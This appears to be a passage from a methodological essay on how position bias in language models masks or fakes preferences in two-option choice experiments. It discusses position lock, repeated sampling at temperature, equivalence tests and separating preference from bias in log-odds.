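| $10,000 | 6 | 9 | −3 | A, then B (the money both times) |

This model behaves exactly as GPT-4o did, but it isn't indifferent at $3,000. Without the bias, it would take the money 73% of the time. We should expect this pattern from any biased model that prefers more money, because a large enough sum overcomes the position bias in one direction and a small enough sum in the other. Any sum that leads or trails the car by less than 3 produces "always A". If the bias is constant, the example shows only that the point of indifference lies in the wide range between $1,000 and $10,000.

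GPT-4o did take the options into account in this example, since it responded correctly when the sum changed. Its habit of answering A was confined to a range of offers.

The width of that range could help decide between the explanations. If GPT-4o answers A only when it is indifferent, $3,100 should be enough to make it choose the money in both orders. If the format biases it toward A, it should keep answering A until it prefers the money strongly enough to overcome that bias, which might take another $50 or $5,000. A test that jumps from $3,000 to $10,000 can't distinguish these cases.

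In an online discussion of the paper, a reader who had rerun parts of the experiment suggested treating "this option is in the favoured position" as an outcome with its own utility, and expected it to be worth a great many dollars or lives. The paper's first author replied that models represent indifference through order effects, much as an indifferent person might always pick A. The reader found that argument sensible and came to doubt the suggestion, partly because the favoured position can differ from one question to the next.

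I think the suggestion deserved a better defence.

 

Averaging over the two orders can greatly understate a preference, as the reader's own figures show. Offered a choice between saving one person from a terminal illness (option A) and receiving $30 (option B), GPT-4o-mini chose the $30 with 68% probability. With the options swapped, it chose to save the person with 99.999% probability. The average probability of saving the person is 66%, which suggests a mild preference. But the log-odds of saving the person were -0.75 in the first order and 11.5 in the second. If the bias toward B was equally strong in both orders, it contributed about 6.1 and the preference for saving the person about 5.4, enough for an unbiased model to save the person 99.5% of the time. These numbers are shaky, since the first author got a probability above 95% for saving the person in the original order and the reader's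 own reruns varied. Estimating the preference and the bias together, as the reader proposed, avoids the understatement if the bias is stable enough.

Better evidence for masked preferences comes from Buchanan and Foster, who sorted pairs of portfolios by difficulty and counted how often the most likely answer of seven open-weight models was the same letter in both orders:

| Type of pair | Same letter in both orders | Average logit gap due to content |
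|---|---|---|
| One portfolio better on both return and risk | 0% | 6.1 |
| Higher return for higher risk | 14% | 4.2 |
| Equal according to the model's estimated utility | 42% | 1.8 |

Even in the hardest group, the content favoured one portfolio by 1.8 on average, or odds of about 6 to 1. These averages include pairs on which the model's answer followed the content, so the gap was probably smaller where position decided the answer. Still, position decided some answers in the middle group, where few pairs can have been exact ties. Repeated sampling can also reveal a weak preference of this kind, even when the most likely answer doesn't show it.

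*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that when models judge pairs of responses, position matters most if the responses are of similar quality, which fits both explanations. The results in *Tampered ML* (2026) are harder to explain by indifference. In it, models choose between a machine-learning research design and a copy with a planted flaw, and many pick the sound design in one order but not in the other. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the most visible order effects, yet when it chose correctly, its stated reason identified the flaw 92.0% of the time. For the smaller Haiku 4.5, the figure was 75.7%. These percentages cover only the order in which the model chose correctly, so it may have missed the flaw in the other order. If so, the order affected what the model noticed, which isn't indifference either.

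One of the main claims in *Utility Engineering* is that larger models are more decisive on average, which Mazeika and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models' preferences are becoming more complete. But they measure decisiveness after pooling both orders. If larger models have less position bias, their pooled shares will be further from 0.5 even if their preferences are no stronger than those of smaller models.

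### "Always A" as a failed measurement

Won and colleagues start from the same arithmetic but draw the opposite conclusion. They use the term "position lock" for a model giving the same answer letter in both orders, regardless of the options' content. They compare such a model to a student who marks the first option on every question without reading it. If an examiner swaps the options on half the papers, the student will choose each option exactly half the time, and the examiner may mistake this for balanced views.

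Their experiment used 18 dilemmas with no rule that settles the answer, such as candour against care or tradition against innovation. They kept the two options similar in length and framing, and made sure the person in the dilemma was entitled to decide. Nine models from five companies answered each dilemma 40 times in Korean, 20 times in each order, with a single letter. The researchers then summarised how firmly each model took sides with a concentration index:

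$$C = \frac{1}{18}\sum_{i=1}^{18} 2\left|P_i - 0.5\right|$$

Here $P_i$ is the order-averaged share for one of the two values in dilemma $i$. A model that always takes the same side of each dilemma scores 1. A share of 0.93 contributes 0.86, and a share of 0.5 contributes 0. A low score alone doesn't show whether the model is balanced, leans only slightly, or is position-locked.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash (0.06), Claude Opus 4.8 (0.34) and Claude Sonnet 5 (0.48) had the three lowest scores and the most position lock. DeepSeek's majority letter was the same in both orders on all 18 dilemmas, Opus's on 11 and Sonnet's on 9. GPT-5.5 had no locked dilemmas and scored 0.95.

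Across the nine models, the correlation between the index and the share of locked dilemmas was −0.986, but Won and colleagues say this is largely built in. A fully locked dilemma has a share of 0.5 and adds nothing to the index, so the index can't be much higher than the fraction of dilemmas that aren't locked. For Opus, 7 of 18 were unlocked, so its ceiling was about 0.39, and it scored 0.34. Most of the other models were also close to their ceilings. The ceiling is approximate because a dilemma counts as locked when the majority letter stays the same, even if a few answers differ. DeepSeek's score of 0.06, for example, was slightly above its ceiling of 0.

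How firmly a model takes sides on its unlocked dilemmas, where its answer followed the content, is more informative. Opus scored 0.62 on its 7 unlocked dilemmas and 0.17 on the other 11. Sonnet scored 0.87 on its unlocked dilemmas and 0.09 on the rest. Neither model looks especially noncommittal on its unlocked dilemmas, although selecting for these also tends to select for stronger preferences.

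Some apparent lock is pure chance. Take a model that answers every dilemma by tossing a fair coin. In 20 tosses it gets a majority of A's with probability 0.412, a majority of B's with probability 0.412, and a tie with probability 0.176. The chance of the same majority letter in both orders is therefore

$$2 \times 0.412^2 \approx 0.339$$

or about 6 dilemmas out of 18. DeepSeek's 18 are far above this and Opus's 11 are clearly above it ($p \approx 0.017$), but Sonnet's 9 could be chance ($p \approx 0.12$), so Won and colleagues leave Sonnet undetermined. The coin-tosser also gives a useful benchmark for the index. Random variation alone would give it an average score of about 0.13, so DeepSeek's 0.06 was more even than chance would normally produce. Repeating one letter has exactly that effect, because it splits the answers between the two options almost perfectly.

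The chance floor assumes that an indifferent model chooses at random, but language models seldom break ties that way. GPT-4o repeated one letter when the portfolios were identical, and an indifferent model with that habit would be locked on all 18 dilemmas. A lock rate well above 0.339 therefore rules out random choice and shows that the letter settled the answer. The model could still have been indifferent, had a masked preference, or failed to process the options.

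### The same model through a different route

Won and colleagues retested the three lowest scorers, Opus, Sonnet and DeepSeek, to find out whether the models themselves or the test setup caused the low scores. They had first tested Opus and Sonnet through Anthropic's command-line program for subscribers. They then used Anthropic's API directly, and finally turned on reasoning at maximum effort. They had first tested DeepSeek through a general-purpose agent program that left it little room to reason. DeepSeek has no measurement through the API without reasoning, because its API returns an empty answer when reasoning is unavailable.

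| Model | | First client | Direct interface | Reasoning enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Locked share | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| | Index | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Locked share | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| | Index | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Locked share | 1.00 | none | 0.22 |
| | Index | 0.06 | none | 0.63 |

An auditor using the first client would have described Opus as fairly neutral. Switching to the direct interface nearly doubled its index, so the first score probably didn't measure a stable trait of the model.

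Won and colleagues point out that reasoning was off for Opus and Sonnet in both the first client and the direct interface. The jump in the index therefore came from the change of client, although parts of their paper credit reasoning for the whole change. Enabling reasoning left Opus's index about the same and lowered Sonnet's, while further reducing the number of locked dilemmas.

For Opus, the number of locked dilemmas fell further, from seven to four. Even at maximum effort, Opus reasoned on only 127 of 720 attempts, and it never reasoned on nine of the dilemmas. It again had four locked dilemmas in a second batch with a smaller reasoning budget, so the low count may be real, but this is weak evidence that reasoning caused the drop. Sonnet reasoned on 83% of attempts and went from five locked dilemmas to three. DeepSeek's count fell much more, from 18 to 4, but its client was changed at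 the same time as it was allowed to reason.

The instructions that a client adds to the conversation are one likely cause. Adding a generic system prompt for an AI agent to the direct interface moved Opus's choice probabilities by 17 percentage points on average and Sonnet's by about 13. A system prompt can therefore change the answers, but this one didn't reproduce Opus's pattern in the subscription client, whose own prompt is not public.

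The route also affected whether Opus answered. Through the direct interface, it declined 74 of 720 times, sometimes objecting that one letter would misrepresent a judgment that depends on the situation. It never declined in the subscription client or with the generic system prompt. Refusals can also create a false position lock. An early version of the researchers' scoring script searched each reply for any A or B, so it counted 26 of Claude Haiku 4.5's refusals or hedges on one dilemma as choices. Under a stricter rule, that dilemma no longer looked locked.

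Won and colleagues claim that a position-locked answer doesn't measure a value at all, while an answer that follows the content does, although it may depend on the conditions. They don't claim that the reasoning-enabled score is a model's true value, that changing the client changes a model's values, or that they know how often people use models with reasoning turned off.

They also argue that disagreements between models can still be meaningful despite the problem. A locked model has a share near 0.5, so it can't be firmly on the opposite side from another model. When two models' shares are well away from 0.5 and on opposite sides of it, the disagreement is probably about the options. Grok-3 and GPT-5.5 disagreed in this way on ten dilemmas, with both shares more than 0.1 from 0.5.

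### A five-step check for position lock

The practical recommendation is a procedure that needs no access to logits:

1. Ask every question in both orders.
2. For each question, check whether the most common answer letter is the same in both.
3. Report the fraction of locked questions alongside any measure of how firmly the model takes sides.
4. Don't interpret a low score until the lock rate, with its margin of error, is within a tolerance set in advance. Compare it with the chance floor, since failing to detect a lock doesn't show there is none.
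5. If many questions are locked, also report how firmly the model takes sides on the rest, without treating that figure as an estimate for the whole set.

The procedure takes little extra work, because anyone who counterbalances already has the data. It would flag the choice between the car and the $3,000, which looks like a tie when results from both orders are pooled, but it would not show whether GPT-4o was indifferent between them. The fourth step is therefore too strict for finding real ties, because a model that breaks ties by letter will fail it when it is indifferent. Researchers need more evidence for such pairs, such as logits or responses to a series of slightly better offers.

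The second step can also miss a bias. Suppose a model chooses X 95% of the time when X is option A and 55% of the time when X is option B. The most common letter changes with the order, so the question doesn't count as locked, but X's share still differs by 40 percentage points depending on its position. Reporting the two shares separately would reveal this.

### Does reasoning uncover a preference or construct one?

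If a model answers A in both orders when it replies immediately, but consistently picks one option after reasoning, it may have had a preference that the format was masking, or it may have had none and formed one by writing out arguments.

The argument that reasoning uncovers a real preference is strongest for models that developers have trained to reason before answering. If such a model has to answer immediately with a letter, its choice may be weak evidence of how it evaluates the options, just as a person's first word on hearing a question isn't usually their considered view. Li and colleagues found that the position of the relevant document among several affected reasoning models less than other models. However, that task has a correct answer for reasoning to find, and a value dilemma may not have one.

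Reasoning doesn't reliably reduce position bias. Buchanan and Foster asked four small open-weight models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio. The bias toward the first option rose from 0.17 to 2.63 logits in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.38 to 1.52 in Ministral 3 8B and from 0.72 to 2.13 in Gemma 2 9B. In Qwen3 8B, it went from 0.31 toward the first option to 1.14 toward the second. For Llama, a tie that would have split 54 to 46 in favor of the first option instead split 93 to 7. The models also became more sensitive to the portfolios' returns, but the bias grew by a larger factor in all four.

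One explanation is that the order of the options influences the reasoning itself. A model might discuss the first option first, find something good about it, and then treat that as a reason to choose it. *Tampered ML* partly supports this for more capable models. Several of them, especially the Opus models, reasoned longer and reported less confidence when the sound design came second, even when they chose it. If the order can change the arguments, a model can give reasons for a choice that is still an arbitrary tie-break.

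A model's answers can also follow the content of the options without reasoning. In another test by Won and colleagues, the later model Claude Opus 5 answered the dilemmas in English at several effort settings. At the lowest setting it never reasoned, yet only one dilemma was locked and the index was 0.95. At the highest setting it reasoned on 22% of attempts, and neither figure changed much. The researchers take this as evidence that a small reasoning budget doesn't explain position lock, but this model had almost no lock even without reasoning, so the test couldn't show whether reasoning removes it.

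Other results make a single hidden preference less plausible. Translating the dilemmas from Korean into English moved the eight models' choice probabilities by 15 to 26 percentage points on average, and each model changed its choice on two to six of the 18 dilemmas. Some of those were probably close calls, and translation can slightly alter a question's meaning. *Utility Engineering*'s first author also said, in the same online discussion, that letting models reason brought their exchange rates between human lives much closer to one. If reasoning only removed position bias, it should mostly have made faint preferences clearer, but here it seems to have weakened preferences already visible in the immediate answers.

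To test whether reasoning uncovers a masked preference or constructs a new one on locked questions, a researcher could compare the model's answers before and after reasoning. Logits or repeated samples taken before reasoning show which option the model leans toward once the effect of position is removed. If reasoning uncovers a preference, the reasoned answers should match that lean on most questions. If it constructs one, they should match only about half the time, unless the associations that produced the lean also shape the arguments. Separate runs that keep reaching the same option in both orders would show that the result is stable, but not that the preference existed before the model started writing.

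## Can repeated sampling tell a weak preference from none?

A masked preference doesn't show in a model's most likely answer, but it should affect how often the model gives a different one. To test for this, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, put each choice to a model in both orders at temperature 0, and then many more times at temperature 1, where less likely answers also come up. If the model picks one option in clearly more than half of the pooled answers at temperature 1, they infer that it prefers that option, even if position decided every answer at temperature 0.

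Repeated sampling can detect weak effects that can't be seen in a single answer. It is worse at showing that a model has no preference, which requires a different statistical test. A strong position bias can prevent it from doing either.

### Robust, fragile or indifferent

Write $P_t(a)$ for the order-averaged share of option $a$ at temperature $t$. Yin and colleagues sort pairs into three classes:

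- The model has a robust preference for $a$ if $P_0(a) \approx 1$ and $P_1(a) > 0.5$. It picks $a$ in both orders at temperature 0.
- It has a fragile preference for $a$ if $P_0(a) \approx 0.5$ and $P_1(a) > 0.5$. Position decides at temperature 0, but $a$ comes out ahead at temperature 1.
- It is indifferent if $P_0(a) \approx 0.5$ and $P_1(a) = 0.5$.

They call a masked preference "fragile" if sampling can reveal it. In their example, a model gives option $a$ a utility of 5 and option $b$ 5.1, and adds a bonus of 0.2 to whichever comes first. At temperature 0, the model picks $a$ when $a$ is first (5.2 against 5.1) and $b$ when $b$ is first (5.3 against 5), so each option gets half the answers across the two orders.

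To imitate temperature 1, they add a random amount $\varepsilon$ to the first option's utility, with every value between −0.4 and 0.4 equally likely. When $a$ comes first, the model takes it if $5.2 + \varepsilon \geq 5.1$, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least −0.1. When $b$ comes first, the model takes it if $5.3 + \varepsilon \geq 5$, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least −0.3. The whole range is 0.8 wide, which gives

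$$P(a \mid a \text{ first}) = \frac{0.4 + 0.1}{0.8} = 0.625, \qquad P(b \mid b \text{ first}) = \frac{0.4 + 0.3}{0.8} = 0.875$$

Option $b$ therefore wins 37.5% of the time when listed second and 87.5% when listed first. Averaged over the two orders, it wins 62.5% of the time, which shows a preference that was not visible at temperature 0.

The example works because the noise is large compared with the bonus. If the bonus were 0.5, $a$ would lead by 0.4 when first and $b$ by 0.6 when first. The noise couldn't overturn either lead, so the shares would return to 50% each. Sampling from a real model puts no hard limit on the noise, but a strong position bias can still leave very few samples in which the model chooses against the bias.

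### Twelve pairs of colours

Yin and colleagues tried this on GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, all released in 2024. They asked which of two colours was best for a kids' room, using one pair of colours from each of four quality tiers called Ideal, Fair, Plain and Harsh. With 50 repeats per order at temperature 0, every model picked the same position at least 98% of the time in every tier. At temperature 1 they collected 600 answers for each pair, and the more popular colour got these shares:

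| | Ideal | Fair | Plain | Harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 53% (n.s.) | 56% | 55% | 56% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 54% | 51% (n.s.) | 64% | 61% |
| Llama 3 8B | 53% (n.s.) | 54% | 52% (n.s.) | 65% |

The four shares marked "n.s." did not differ significantly from an even split, and the other eight did. The largest share came from Llama, which favoured hot pink over burgundy. In a parallel experiment with résumés, five of twelve pairs had a significant winner.

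The researchers conclude that order effects are not just a way of breaking ties, because at temperature 0 a model will pick the option it likes less if that option is in a favored position. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) supports this with newer evidence. It measured how certain a model was of each option shown alone, then shuffled the list. Shuffling changed the answer on more than a third of questions when certainty was below 0.8. It also changed the answer on 7% of questions when certainty was 0.999 or higher, where a tie is implausible.

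The colour results can't show how common masked preferences are, because Yin and colleagues selected pairs in which neither colour consistently won. That selection partly explains the near-total reliance on position at temperature 0. It also makes the effects look small, since it excluded pairs with a strong preference.

A bigger problem is that the shares may reflect the colours' names rather than the colours themselves. GPT-4o-mini's Harsh pair was Onyx against Obsidian, two names for something close to black, and the model chose Onyx 56% of the time ($p = 0.003$). This is unlikely to reflect a preference between the colours. The models answered by writing out a colour's name, so a slightly higher tendency to write one name could produce the same result. Repeated sampling can separate an effect of content from an effect of position, but not an effect of the colour from an effect of its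 name. Replacing each name with a synonym or a colour code would help to separate those two effects.

### How many of the eight are real?

Testing many pairs produces false positives. If all twelve pairs were exact ties, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or 46%. If a model had no preferences, testing all 124,750 possible pairs of outcomes in the experiment by Mazeika and colleagues at the same level would produce about 6,200 false positives.

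The reported p-values for the colours are also consistent with one-sided tests, which are too lenient unless the researchers predicted the winning colour in advance. Doubling the values to make them two-sided leaves seven significant pairs. Holm's correction, which requires a p-value below 0.05/12 for the strongest result, 0.05/11 for the next, and so on, leaves three. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is meant to keep false positives to 5% of the reported findings on average, leaves six. The three pairs with shares above 60% remain significant throughout. Holm's correction suits a study in which a single false claim would be a serious problem, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first screening.

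In another respect the test is too strict. It treats the 600 answers as 600 tosses of a fair coin, but a model that chooses mostly by position varies much less than that. GPT-4o-mini's Ideal pair, Aqua Mist and Soft Sky Blue, split about 315 to 285. In 100 of these answers, the model picked the first colour 98 times, a rate that would give only about a dozen exceptions in 600. Choosing purely by position would give exactly 300 to 300, so Aqua Mist must have won at least 15 times when it was listed second. Hardly any of the exceptions can therefore have gone to Soft Sky Blue.

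If the model were indifferent, each exception would be equally likely to favour either colour, and a split of 17 to 2 or more lopsided would happen less than once in a thousand tries. So the model probably prefers one colour in this pair too, although the original test counts the pair as undecided. When position decides most answers, comparing the number of exceptions in each direction is a better test, and it uses the same data.

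### The favoured position changes with quality

The same experiment turned up a pattern that makes position bias harder to correct. The models favoured the first option when both options were good, and the second when both were poor. These are the shares of answers that went to the first option at temperature 1:

| | Best tier | Second tier | Third tier | Worst tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours: GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
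| Colours: Claude 3 Haiku | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Colours: Llama 3 8B | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| Résumés: GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Résumés: Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Résumés: Llama 3 8B | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |

The colour results alone would be weak evidence, because each figure comes from a single pair and the researchers used different colours for different models. A tier's result could reflect something peculiar to its pair. The résumés cover four professions and show the same decline, which makes an effect of quality more credible. (Position also mattered more than the candidates' names or gender.)

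Yin and colleagues suggest that a model compares each option with an implicit reference point from its training data, which inflates options above that point and penalises those below it. They concede that this doesn't readily explain why GPT-4o-mini at temperature 0 always picked the middle one of three Plain colours. They also propose treating a strong lean to the first option as a sign that both options are good. This would need calibrating for each model, because in the second colour tier Llama picked the first option 86% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku 15%.

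It is uncertain whether current models do this. The researchers repeated the colour test on Claude 4 Sonnet, a 2025 model, which chose the first option 91% of the time in the Ideal tier and 16%, 4% and 2% of the time in the others. This clearly replicates the earlier result, but the test again used only one pair per tier, and newer models have since replaced Claude 4 Sonnet.

Later studies bear on the question only indirectly. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared 30 models on choices between short-term and long-term options and found that the strength of order bias varied with the time horizon in the question. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), most models showed little position bias when choosing from randomly ordered lists, and less than the human participants. The bias may therefore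 be smaller in many newer models, but an estimate from one set of pairs may not apply to another.

### Showing that a pair is tied

The definition of indifference requires the model to choose each option exactly half the time, and no number of answers can establish that. In practice, a researcher who uses the definition will call a pair tied whenever the test finds no significant difference. This is a mistake because a small enough experiment will miss any difference. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) warns against the same mistake in another setting.

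How small is too small? With 100 answers, a standard two-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting a preference only if the true share is about 0.64 or more. With 600 answers, that threshold falls to about 0.56. To detect a share of $p$ with the same 80% chance, a researcher needs roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

answers, which comes to about 780 for $p = 0.55$.

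To show a tie, the researcher has to reverse the burden of proof. An equivalence test starts with a margin $\Delta$, the largest departure from 0.5 that would be too small to matter. Two one-sided tests then check whether the share is above $0.5 - \Delta$ and whether it is below $0.5 + \Delta$. If both pass at the 5% level, the pair is tied to within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside it. If the true share is exactly 0.5, an 80% chance of passing takes about

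$$n \approx \left(\frac{(1.645 + 1.28) \times 0.5}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

answers, or about 210 for a margin of 0.1.

| Distance from 0.5 | Answers needed to detect a preference this large | Answers needed to show a tie within this margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 190 | 210 |
| 0.05 | 780 | 860 |
| 0.02 | 4,900 | 5,350 |

By this standard, all four undecided colour pairs are tied to within 0.1, because their 90% intervals extend only about 0.034 either side of the observed share. Five of the eight pairs with a significant winner, those with shares of 54% to 56%, are also tied to within 0.1. Both results can hold for the same pair, because an effect can be real but too small to matter. For example, *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, found that the accuracy of four models differed detectably between the languages, but by at most 4.8 percentage points, well within the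 study's 10-point margin.

The conclusion depends on the margin, and a researcher who picks it after seeing the data can make almost any pair a tie. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justified a margin of 5 points by comparing it with gaps of 30 to 48 points between groups of models, and also reported results for 3 and 7 points. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reported the tightest margin the data would support instead of picking one. This seems better for preferences, because there is no agreed size below which a preference stops mattering.

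### Position bias can fake a tie

Position bias can hide a preference from an equivalence test, and collecting more answers won't fix this. If a model picks the same position in 95% of its answers, its order-averaged share must lie between 0.45 and 0.55, whatever it prefers. A test with a margin of 0.1 will therefore classify nearly every such pair as equivalent. This would include the preference in the previous section's table that would win 73% of the time without bias, because its share falls to 55% or 51% under strong bias.

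The résumé experiment probably contains examples. Seven of its twelve pairs had no significant winner, and in four of those, the model picked the same position at least 99% of the time in a separate batch of 192 comparisons at temperature 1. We can learn almost nothing about such a model's preference from a 50% share.

When a researcher can read the model's probabilities, it makes more sense to set the margin on the logit scale. *Words Speak Louder Than Order* (Fitch, 2026) did this with Gemma 4-e4b, a small open-weight Google model. The model read two conflicting notes, for instance one recommending "Agile" and the other "Waterfall", and had to choose a word. Fitch swapped both the order of the notes and which word each one recommended, then averaged the log-odds over the four versions to separate the effects of position, source and word.

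Fitch used an equivalence test to check whether the effect of position was trivial, with a margin of 0.15 in log-odds, enough to turn an even split into about 54 to 46. None of the ten test conditions showed a trivial effect. In eight, the whole confidence interval lay beyond the margin, so the bias was too large to ignore. In the other two, the interval straddled the margin, so the result was inconclusive. A test for preferences could apply the same procedure to the effect of the options' content, and it should keep "undecided" as a possible verdict.

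### What temperature can and can't do

If temperature 1 reveals a preference that temperature 0 hides, a still higher temperature might reveal more. Temperature divides every logit gap, so it shrinks the position bias and the preference together. Suppose a model prefers X by 1 logit. The order-averaged share of X then depends on the temperature and on the position bias as follows:

| Temperature | No bias | Bias of 3 logits | Bias of 5 logits |
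|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 51% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 55% | 51% |
| 2 | 62% | 57% | 54% |
| 3 | 58% | 57% | 54% |
| 10 | 52% | 52% | 52% |

Without bias, raising the temperature only makes the preference harder to detect. With strong bias, raising it helps at first, because the model makes more exceptions to its habit, and then hurts as the answers become nearly random. The biased model doesn't come close at any temperature to the 73% that an unbiased one would show at temperature 1. This is also a reason to doubt the researchers' suggestion that the share at temperature 1 measures how strong a preference is.

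An older test in *BiasBusters* (2025), which studied how models select among tools, fits the table's general pattern. Raising GPT-3.5's temperature from 0 to 2 lowered its average bias score from about 0.350 to 0.285. Its choices became less extreme, but its favourites stayed similar overall.

High temperatures can also make a model less accurate. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) raised the temperature of thirteen models from 0.7 to 1.3, and six of them lost between 17 and 38 points on a knowledge and reasoning benchmark. The rest lost 10 at most. A model has fewer chances to go wrong in a one-letter answer than in a long solution, but if it breaks down at 1.3, its choices at 2 can't reliably show a weak preference.

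Temperature affects a ranking of many options much less than it affects a single close pair. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reran a comparison of 15 countries on Llama 3.3 70B at temperatures from 0 to 0.8, and every ranking stayed almost identical to the one at temperature 1, with an average rank correlation of at least 0.976. Mazeika and colleagues found that the estimated values from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated above 0.99 across temperatures, and that the number of repeats had more influence. Most pairs in a ranking aren't close, so the ranking can stay stable even if a few near-ties change, and its stability is not evidence about those near-ties.

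A researcher with access to logits doesn't need to sample. One pass per order of the options gives the exact odds between two single-token answers, and the researcher can use these to calculate the share at any temperature. Fitch's whole study took 784 passes. Detecting a single share of 0.55 by sampling takes about as many answers.

### A thousand repeats of one prompt

Repeating a question at temperature 0 adds almost no new evidence, so fifty identical answers count as roughly one observation. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) notes that its three runs at that setting were not independent samples, because they differed only through small irregularities in the servers and hardware.

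Answers at temperature 1 vary independently, but only around the odds set by one particular prompt. If another wording would have produced different odds, more repeats of the first won't reveal it. Suppose, for illustration, that a model's share for option X varies from wording to wording with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard error of the estimated share, for $W$ wordings and $n$ answers in total, is about

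$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1^2}{W} + \frac{0.25}{n}}$$

Six hundred answers to one wording give a standard error of 0.10, no better than 24 independent coin tosses. Spreading the 600 answers over 20 wordings reduces the standard error to 0.03. The sample sizes in the earlier table therefore apply to claims about one prompt, and the number of wordings matters more than the number of answers for claims about the model.

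Wording can have a large effect. Fitch found that the bias toward the first note varied about fivefold with changes in the surrounding text, though the disagreement between the notes stayed the same. In research by Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia, reported by Columbia Business School (2025), pooling several differently worded prompts cancelled out a bias toward the first option. Like counterbalancing, pooling doesn't recover a preference that the bias hid.

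### Models without a temperature setting

The method is becoming harder to apply to the models that people most want to study. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and the other sampling settings, and says they can't turn reasoning off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* says that the model accepts a temperature setting and returns log-probabilities only when reasoning effort is set to "none".

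When a model answers immediately, repeated sampling at the default temperature can largely replace sampling at temperature 0. With enough repeats, the most common answer for each order of the options is the one temperature 0 would have given, so the same data can separate robust preferences from fragile ones. When a model reasons first, the share of samples choosing each option instead measures how often the model's reasoning ends at that option.

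A more serious difficulty is that many newer models hardly vary their answers. In screening questions for *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), 82.7% of model-question combinations produced the same answer in all 33 draws, 21 in one order and 12 in the other. Those answers at least depended on the content rather than the order. But *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that a consistent answer needn't reflect a ranking. It gave Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open-weight model OSS-120B sixty pairs of bundles that the preferences stated in the prompt left unranked. Neither model ever declined to rank a pair, at temperature 0 or 1, and both used the same fixed rule for comparing items in order of priority.

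Sampling the same prompt repeatedly can't expose a tie-breaking rule that always gives the same answer to that prompt. The researcher has to change the prompt, by rewording the question or altering a detail that shouldn't matter. The share of prompts that produce a given answer then shows how well that answer holds up across prompts, so it can't be read as the probability of getting the answer from any one prompt.

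## How can preference and position bias be estimated from the same answers?

Asking a question in both orders gives two choice rates, which the order-averaged share merges into one number. A researcher who keeps the rates separate can estimate both the preference and the position bias, even when position decides the most likely answer both times. Sports statisticians do the same with home advantage, which is equivalent to position bias.

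### Two orders, two unknowns

Let $d$ be the strength of a model's preference for X over Y in logits (the earlier tables called it $v$). As before, $b$ is its bias toward the first option, from position and label together. The log-odds of choosing the first option are

$$L_{X\text{ first}} = b + d, \qquad L_{Y\text{ first}} = b - d$$

Half the sum gives the bias, and half the difference gives the preference:

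$$b = \frac{L_{X\text{ first}} + L_{Y\text{ first}}}{2}, \qquad d = \frac{L_{X\text{ first}} - L_{Y\text{ first}}}{2}$$

Suppose a model chooses the first option 95% of the time when X comes first and 90% of the time when Y does. The log-odds of choosing the first option are $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$ and $\ln(0.90/0.10) \approx 2.20$, so the position bias $b$ is about 2.57 (their average) and the preference for X, $d$, is about 0.37 (half their difference). Without the bias, the model would choose X 59% of the time. Averaging X's share over the two orders gives only $(0.95 + 0.10)/2 = 0.525$, which looks like a tie.

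Position bias masks a preference exactly when $d$ is smaller in size than $b$. In that case $b + d$ and $b - d$ have the same sign. If both are positive, the option listed first is the most likely answer in both orders, and if both are negative, the option listed second is. In the example, $d$ is 0.37 and $b$ is 2.57, so at temperature 0 the model would pick the option listed first every time.

The gap between 0.59 and 0.525 follows from a general rule. Let $P_d$ be the share that X would get without bias. Then

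$$\bar{P}(X) - 0.5 = (P_d - 0.5) \times \frac{1 - t^2}{1 - u^2t^2}$$

where $t$ is how much more often a model with bias $b$ and no preference would pick the first option than the second, and $u$ is how much more often an unbiased model with preference $d$ would pick X than Y. Here $t$ is 0.86 and $u$ is 0.18, so the fraction is 0.27. Averaging shrinks a lead of 9.2 percentage points to 2.5.

Estimating the preference of a biased model takes many answers, because the preference shows only in the few answers that go against the bias. With 100 answers in each order, the example has 5 such answers in one order and 10 in the other. The 95% interval for $d$ runs from about −0.18 to 0.93, which includes 0, or no preference. With 300 answers in each order, it runs from 0.05 to 0.69. If the model chose the first-listed option 99% of the time in both orders, it would need about 25 times as many answers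 for the same precision as an unbiased model near a tie.

### Values estimated from averaged shares

In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) apply these equations to models that judge which of two responses is better. They prove that if there is any bias, averaging over the two orders pulls every preference toward 0.5 but never reverses it. If the bias is the same for every pair, the averaged shares also rank the pairs correctly by strength of preference.

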